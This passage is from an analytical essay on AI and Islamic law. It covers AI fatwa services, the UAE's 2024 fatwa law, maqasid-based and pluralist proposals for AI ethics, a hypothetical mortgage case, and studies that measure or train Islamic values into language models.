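Tsourlaki offers this distrust as one explanation for Virtual Ifta's failure. Her survey only partly supports this, because she asked about fatwas *issued* by a computer, while Virtual Ifta retrieved fatwas written by people. More than half of her respondents already used archives that did much the same thing. Her other suggestion, that the publicity led people to expect a machine that could reason, fits the answers better. The Egyptian researchers she cites also found that believers would forgive a mufti's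 mistake but not a much milder one by AI. An institution that exaggerates the role of AI may therefore lose trust for no benefit.

### Who decides which fatwas count

Tsourlaki is more worried about the people who control these systems than about the machines. If a state institution chooses which fatwas enter the database, replaces those it dislikes and gives one answer to each question, users may never learn that qualified scholars disagree. One of the al-Azhar employees told her that the system would "leave no space for wrong ideology". She fears that rulings based on one school of law and the circumstances of one country could govern Sunni Muslims everywhere.

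She also doubts the institutions' motives. She thinks Egypt and the Gulf states are competing for influence over Muslims in the diaspora, and that AI fatwas served mainly as publicity. Al-Azhar's announcement supports her view, since the system was still at the design stage more than two years later. But the rivalry has not prevented cooperation. Sharjah 24's *UAE and Egypt discuss AI integration in fatwa issuance* (2025) reports that a senior Emirati religious official met Ayyad in Cairo that August to discuss using AI to deliver accurate fatwas.

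The authorities reply that an open market in fatwas is dangerous. Ahmed Al Haddad, who directs IACAD's fatwa section, defended Virtual Ifta in 2019 as a way to keep people from consulting non-specialists. At the Cairo conference in August 2025, Omar Al Derei, vice chairman of the UAE Council for Fatwa, called for secure databases and for institutions that would stop extremists from exploiting fatwas, GDN Online reported. Tsourlaki's own evidence gives this argument some support. She cites the French teacher whom an eighteen-year-old beheaded in October 2020. France's interior minister said someone had issued a fatwa against the teacher before the killing.

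But a service that answers questions about prayer will do little to stop extremism. Some of the scholars in *Cyber-Sheikh* made this point about Virtual Ifta, which did not cover religious violence. Others objected that a government, not a religious organisation, had created the chatbot. Al-Azhar's plan addresses the danger more directly by giving priority to subjects such as jihadism. It also gives the centre more power to decide what counts as deviant. Ibn Taymiyya's divorce fatwa would have been an obvious candidate for correction in its day, and a category that covers both a call to murder and an unpopular view on divorce is too broad.

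A database could show disagreement by storing all four schools' answers to the question about the bangles and displaying each one. *Fatwā and AI* lists consistency as an advantage of AI, and it is one if two people who follow the same school and ask the same question get the same answer. Tsourlaki's fear is justified when an institution also gives everyone the same answer on matters where the schools legitimately differ.

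A single official answer is hard to give in Shia practice because a Twelver believer follows a particular senior jurist. A useful database would have to keep each jurist's rulings separate. Pimentel reports that Iran's Qom Seminary, the largest Shia institution in the world, has partnered with the city's leading AI research centre, and that religious leaders in Iran describe AI as one more tool for clerics.

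The United Arab Emirates (UAE) controls fatwas through law as well as software. Its *Federal Law No. (3) of 2024 Regarding the UAE Council for Fatwa* distinguishes public fatwas, on contemporary issues that affect the country's stability or could divide society, from private ones on worship and personal transactions. Only the Council may issue public fatwas, which, unlike ordinary fatwas, bind individuals and government bodies. Official bodies may issue private fatwas and license their own muftis to do so. No one, including the Council, may issue a fatwa on a matter that existing law regulates.

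Anyone who issues a private fatwa to the public without a licence or permit faces a fine of 10,000 to 200,000 dirhams (about $2,700 to $54,000), and a court can block an offending website for up to a year. The same fines apply to people who publicly question the Council's fatwas, though they may ask the Council to reconsider a fatwa. Any prosecution requires a written request from the Council's chairman or his delegate.

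The law does not mention AI, but it defines a fatwa as the expression of a sharia opinion on any public or private matter, and it covers companies and digital platforms. A firm that offered a fatwa chatbot in the UAE would probably need a licence. It is less clear whether a general chatbot that occasionally answers a question about zakat would need one. The listed offences apply to those who issue, publish or dispute fatwas, so the woman with the bangles would not break this law by asking.

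In July 2026 the Council urged the public to use only official fatwa institutions and warned against websites, anonymous accounts and unlicensed individuals, according to *UAE urges public to seek fatwas only from official authorities* (Ata, 2026). At its November meeting, the Council reviewed a summary of its monitoring of content that breaks the rules, Al Bayan reported.

The law is stronger evidence for Tsourlaki's concern than any of the AI services. It allows the schools to disagree about jewellery, because that is a private matter, but a qualified scholar who openly disputes the Council's ruling on a public question risks a fine, whether the ruling reaches people through a chatbot or in print.

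## Whether AI should follow Islamic objectives or standards shared across traditions

In June 2026 al-Azhar's Grand Imam, Ahmad al-Tayyeb, warned about AI without ethical controls. Few people in this debate would dispute the need for such controls, but they disagree about whose ethics the controls should reflect. The question extends beyond fatwas because a chatbot that advises someone on a mortgage, a dying parent or a job offer gives some considerations more weight than others, even when nobody mentions religion.

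### The five objectives and their ranking

Muslim scholars who want AI to follow Islamic values usually start from the maqasid al-sharia, the objectives of Islamic law. Al-Ghazali, a jurist who died in 1111, listed five things that the law protects: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists inferred these objectives from existing rules. For example, the ban on wine protects the intellect, and the ban on theft protects property. Jurists can then use the objectives to judge something the texts never mention, such as a new drug.

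Jurists also rank interests by how much depends on them. Necessities (*daruriyyat*) are things without which any of the five objectives, such as religion or life, would collapse. Needs (*hajiyyat*) spare people hardship, which is why a traveller may shorten some prayers. Refinements (*tahsiniyyat*) make life more decent, like clean clothes for prayer. A necessity normally outweighs a need, and a need outweighs a refinement, so a doctor may examine parts of a patient's body that modesty would otherwise keep covered.

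Privacy and algorithmic bias are not on al-Ghazali's list, so scholars have to connect them to it or bring in other principles. Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, do both. They base privacy on the Qur'an's prohibition of spying and on *amana*, the duty to honour a trust. They also defend autonomy by arguing that God judges people by what they intend and choose, so an algorithm that decides someone's loan or medical treatment without their understanding takes away part of their responsibility before God. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) adds the protection of honour, which some jurists count as a sixth objective.

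The Yaqeen Institute, an American Muslim research organisation, published a more developed proposal in June 2026, *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) concede that the universal objectives are "too broad to directly regulate complex algorithms", so they narrow them in steps. They first derive an aim for digital technology from the protection of the intellect, which is that AI should support people's moral reasoning and not pose as a replacement for it. They then derive design rules from that aim, that a system should disclose its limits and send personal religious questions to a qualified scholar.

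Together, the two proposals would have a developer do roughly the following.

| Issue | Islamic basis | What a developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Ban on spying; trust; human dignity | Treat user data as a trust and put surveillance tools under open oversight |
| Bias | Justice, even against one's own interest | Diversify the training data and test for prejudice against Muslims and others |
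| Autonomy | Intention; protection of the intellect | Explain the system's limits and leave moral decisions to people |
| Accountability | Answerability before God; liability for harm | Add checks and human approval, and compensate people for foreseeable harm |

AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the idea that an AI system could itself be liable, which some scholars at Doha were willing to consider. Classical jurists distinguished a person who causes harm directly from one who sets it in motion, and both must be morally accountable humans. AbuTaleb and colleagues also reject the comparison between a developer and the parent of a child who breaks something in a shop. A developer can constrain a model with confidence thresholds and human approval, so a company that releases an immature system into a risky setting is accountable for the result.

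When objectives conflict, they turn to *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. Preventing harm generally comes before securing benefit, and definite harms count for more than speculative benefits. Their model is the Qur'an's verse on wine and gambling, according to which both have some benefit but their sin is greater. Nobody may use balancing, however, to permit something that is clearly forbidden.

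AbuTaleb and colleagues apply the method to fatwas and conclude that AI may pass on settled rulings and help scholars with research, but may not issue fatwas by itself. They class easier access to guidance as a refinement and the protection of religion from error as a necessity, so they give protection priority. The first classification is doubtful, because they also write that for many Muslims in minority communities the alternative to AI is no guidance at all. Their rule would let a chatbot teach a new convert how to pray, but not decide by itself whether her marriage to a non-Muslim is still valid, since that is a personal question on which jurists differ. An answer to that question is surely more than a refinement to her.

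### Two readings of maslaha

Elmahjub (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, argues from Islamic sources for pluralist benchmarks, or standards for judging AI that draw on more than one ethical tradition. He objects that the debate has been mostly Western but does not want to replace one set of answers with another. His central concept is maslaha, or benefit, which he defines as a state of affairs in harmony with the divine will. Muslims can read it in terms of welfare or duty, and he finds support for both in Islamic jurisprudence.

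Suppose a health ministry wants to train a diagnostic model on all patients' records without asking them. On the welfare reading, a jurist could approve if the model would save many lives. On the duty reading, the patients entrusted their records to a doctor, and saving many lives does not by itself release the ministry from that trust. Al-Ghazali's examples support both readings. He allowed an army to shoot at enemies who were using Muslim captives as shields if the whole community would otherwise perish, but he did not allow the passengers of a sinking ship to throw one person overboard to save the rest.

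This makes it difficult to speak of a single Islamic position on a technology. Amana Raquib, who favours an Islamic virtue ethics for AI, criticised Elmahjub's article. His reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, lists four points in dispute, including the interpretation of maslaha, how he represents standard Islamic values, and how he applies jurisprudence to technology. AbuTaleb and colleagues, who hold firmer views about the content of Islamic ethics, still endorse pluralist benchmarking, provided that Muslims remain committed to truth as grounded in God.

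Mohammed Ghaly is a professor at the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) in Qatar, where he works on Islam and biomedical ethics. In his April 2023 talk *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, he argues that Muslims cannot deal with AI through separate rulings on each product, and that some questions also make them reconsider their view of the world. He gives the example of engineers who asked religious scholars whether they were allowed to build humanoid robots. The scholars' replies involve ensoulment, the belief that God breathes a spirit into a human being, and therefore the question of what separates a person from a convincing copy.

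Ghaly also examines official AI documents in which the Gulf states adopt principles found in codes everywhere, such as fairness and explainability, while insisting on the region's religious and cultural context. In his view, governments have to balance the two. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the Riyadh Charter, the code for the Islamic world that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy reviewed at Doha.

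In *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Ghaly finds nothing in the Islamic tradition that would prevent Muslims from adopting AI at work, as long as they take precautions to preserve the moral values of work. He cites the automata that flourished in Islamic civilisation as a good precedent.

### The case for shared standards

Secular pluralists would train AI on standards that people of many faiths and none can share, with no religion as the authority. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence takes this approach. It is based on human rights and dignity, and its core values include diversity and inclusiveness. UNESCO's 193 member states, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, adopted it in November 2021.

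The argument for shared standards is partly about fairness. A company that offers one chatbot worldwide serves Muslims, Hindus, Christians and atheists, sometimes in the same household. If Islamic law governed its answers, a Hindu user could reasonably object, as a Muslim could to a chatbot governed by Catholic doctrine. Muslims living as minorities would benefit from shared standards as much as anyone.

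If AI followed Islamic objectives, somebody would also have to speak for Islam by choosing among the schools of law and between the two readings of maslaha. A government might take on that role, and the Emirati law on fatwas shows how far a state can go in protecting its own choice from criticism. Under shared standards, a Muslim can still get an answer from the Maliki school by asking for one, but the company does not impose it on anybody else.

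Muslim critics reply that the shared standard is less neutral than it sounds. AbuTaleb and colleagues worry that models trained mainly on English and Western material will gradually recast Islamic law in liberal and secular terms. *JaleesBench* (Kadous, Olsen and Hwang, 2026) describes a study that offers some evidence of a related problem. The study covered 27 models and 150 everyday ethical questions on topics such as grief, relationships and honesty. The models brought up religion less than people in a survey expected. They were more likely to mention it in response to abstract questions about existence than in the practical situations where people rely on it most.

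That study concerns religion in general and does not show a bias against Islam. A secular pluralist could also accept the finding and ask for better models, since a chatbot that leaves out what matters to a grieving believer does not serve everyone equally. The finding doesn't refute the case for shared standards, but developers can't assume that their current models meet them.

### Whether a machine can carry wisdom

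Some critics reject the starting point of both sides because they think computation cannot convey Islamic wisdom at all. They draw on the philosophers Seyyed Hossein Nasr and Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas. Nasr distinguishes reason, which analyses and calculates, from the intellect, through which a person can know sacred truth directly. Al-Attas describes knowledge as the arrival of meaning in the soul. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next. If Nasr and al-Attas are right, it has no soul to receive meaning, and training it on more Islamic texts would only make it better at imitating Islamic wisdom.

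Yaqub Chaudhary argues that modern AI grew out of a materialist view of intelligence and human nature that conflicts with the Islamic one. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026) presents a milder version of this critique, in which the Islamic tradition is a different account of knowledge that allows for the *ghayb*, or unseen, and not just another set of values for engineers to accommodate.

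However, a model could pass on wisdom it does not possess, as a printed collection of fatwas can. The critique is stronger when the model has to judge for itself what matters most in someone's life. Even then, a believer can be cautious without a theory of the soul. AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that a scholar's accountability would distinguish him from a model even if human thought were also a kind of computation.

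### One mortgage, several answers

The following case is hypothetical, and no chatbot produced the answers in it. Suppose the woman with the gold bangles has a brother, Karim, who rents a flat in Lyon with his wife and two children. A bank offers them a mortgage of €250,000 over 25 years at 4 percent. They would pay about €146,000 in interest. They have found no Islamic lender. Karim asks a chatbot whether he may accept the mortgage.

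The Qur'an forbids *riba*, and most jurists hold that this covers the interest on a home loan. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy has taken that view of bank interest since 1985. In 1999, however, the European Council for Fatwa and Research allowed Muslims in Europe to take an interest-bearing mortgage if they had no workable alternative. The home had to be for the buyer's household, and the buyer could not already own a home or be able to buy one without the loan. The Council relied on the maxim that a need can have the force of a necessity, and secondarily on an old Hanafi opinion about contracts in non-Muslim lands. Opponents replied that a tenant already has shelter, and that the Hanafi opinion let Muslims receive interest but not pay it.

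A chatbot that followed only the Shafi'i school would probably tell Karim no, because he has somewhere to live and so cannot plead necessity, and advise him to keep renting or look for a seller who accepts instalments. This answer is clear and a scholar could easily check it. But Karim would not learn that a council of scholars had considered families like his and ruled the other way.

A chatbot guided by the maqasid would need more information about the family. If the landlord is about to evict them and they can find no other home, the purchase is close to a necessity. If they only want a garden, it is a refinement. Most families fall somewhere between, and the ranking doesn't settle their case, because scholars disagree about whether a *need* can suspend the ban on interest. A developer who followed the European Council would have the chatbot answer yes, on conditions. One who regarded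 the ban as clear would apply the limit that AbuTaleb and colleagues set on balancing, and the chatbot would give the same answer as the Shafi'i chatbot.

A pluralist chatbot would tell Karim that most jurists forbid the loan, explain who permits it and on what conditions, and ask whether he follows a particular school. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who similarly recommend that an AI system either name its school of law or give answers from several sources. This would give Karim the fullest account, but he would still have to decide, and he might simply pick the answer he wanted.

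A secular pluralist could accept the third answer too, because Karim asked a religious question. The two approaches would differ if he asked only whether the family can afford the repayments. A chatbot built on shared standards would just calculate the answer. If it were built on Islamic objectives, those would be a reason for it to mention riba too, and arguably to mention it even to his Christian neighbour.

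### Too general, or too familiar

Karim's case supports the common objection that the maqasid are too general to settle real conflicts. Two jurists can agree on all five objectives and their ranking and still disagree about the mortgage because they classify a home differently. AbuTaleb and colleagues face the same problem with facial recognition, which can help police find missing children but which China has used to persecute Uyghurs. They say scholars must determine which policy does less harm, but do not determine it themselves.

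They could answer that the objectives (maqasid) were never meant to work alone. Jurists also use specific rulings, legal maxims and knowledge of the circumstances, and the narrower aims for digital technology are supposed to supply the missing detail. That is a fair description of how Islamic law works, and secular codes have the same limitation. UNESCO's document includes both privacy and safety but gives no formula for trading one against the other. Even so, the maqasid can't direct an AI system until somebody has decided how to classify the interests at stake.

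Another objection is that many proposals restate secular principles in Islamic terms. Kannike and Fahm recommend diverse training data, transparency and cooperation between disciplines, as almost any secular ethics committee would. The literature review *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective* treats the protection of the intellect as a reason to fight misinformation, which secular codes also oppose.

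The overlap between Islamic and secular standards isn't necessarily a fault, because a Muslim engineer may take transparency more seriously as a duty to God than as company policy, and secular pluralists hope for shared conclusions. Still, a proposal adds little to the design of AI if a developer would build the same product without it. By that test, the ban on autonomous fatwas, the refusal to let other considerations override clear prohibitions, and the treatment of interest are real additions, while much of the writing on bias and privacy adds little.

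### What developers have built and measured

An early experiment shows how hard it is to measure faithfulness to Islam. *Building Domain-Specific LLMs Faithful To The Islamic Worldview* (Patel, Kane and Patel, 2023) compared models' answers to 100 questions with those on the fatwa website IslamQA.info. Training GPT-3.5 on 400 other answers from the site raised its similarity score from 0.352 to 0.403, where 1 is a perfect match. Letting it search a collection of hadiths instead did not help. But the score measured resemblance to one website's answers, so a sound answer from another school could have scored lower.

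The developers of Ansari, an assistant that has handled more than 140,000 conversations since June 2023, wrote its values into a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. They have published the prompt for anyone to inspect (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026, *Ansari*). It places the assistant in the Sunni tradition and tells it to present the main positions without declaring any legitimate one definitively correct. Ansari nevertheless leaned towards the Shafi'i school on a public test. The developers acknowledge that the underlying commercial model has broadly Western values, which instructions only partly offset.

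Instructions can have a large effect, though. On *JaleesBench*, which measures whether an assistant keeps to an appropriate stance when a user pushes back, a single page of guidance raised Ansari's score from 0.48 to 0.84. Kadous helped create both Ansari and the test, so an outside replication would be useful.

The most direct attempt to train Islamic values into a model comes from Qatar. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) had seven experts question language models for about a year, looking for answers that conflicted with Islamic ethics, theology or jurisprudence. The experts then wrote, corrected or approved better answers. The resulting 2,782 examples made up less than a thousandth of the material used to fine-tune a small model, Gemma 3-4B. The preferred answers could challenge a question's assumptions about rights or autonomy, rather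 than simply adding Qur'anic verses to a secular answer.

Three senior experts then compared this model with an otherwise identical one on 150 new questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model with the Islamic examples in 51.3 percent of judgements and the other in 14.4 percent, and called the rest ties or failures by both. Adding 5,386 pairs of better and worse answers produced no clear gain. The score on a test of Islamic knowledge hardly changed (74.21 percent before, 74.01 after), so the training seems to have affected how the model answered more than the information it contained.

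The result is encouraging but has several weaknesses. The judges had helped to write the framework, and they agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.142 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The new model's answers were also longer, averaging 340 words against 152, and longer answers tended to win. Sencar and colleagues consider some of the extra length necessary to explain context and disagreement, but they cannot separate the benefit of those explanations from a simple preference for longer answers. They also did not test the five objectives specifically, because their framework draws on Islamic thought more broadly.

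The experts' list of failures is relevant to both sides of the debate. They faulted answers that stayed neutral when Islamic sources supported a clearer position, and answers that brought Islam into a question posed in general terms. By their standard, a chatbot should not lecture Karim's neighbour about interest. The training helps less than it might with Karim's own question. The team left out a small number of examples because reviewers could not agree on the right answer, usually where a question had several plausible interpretations.
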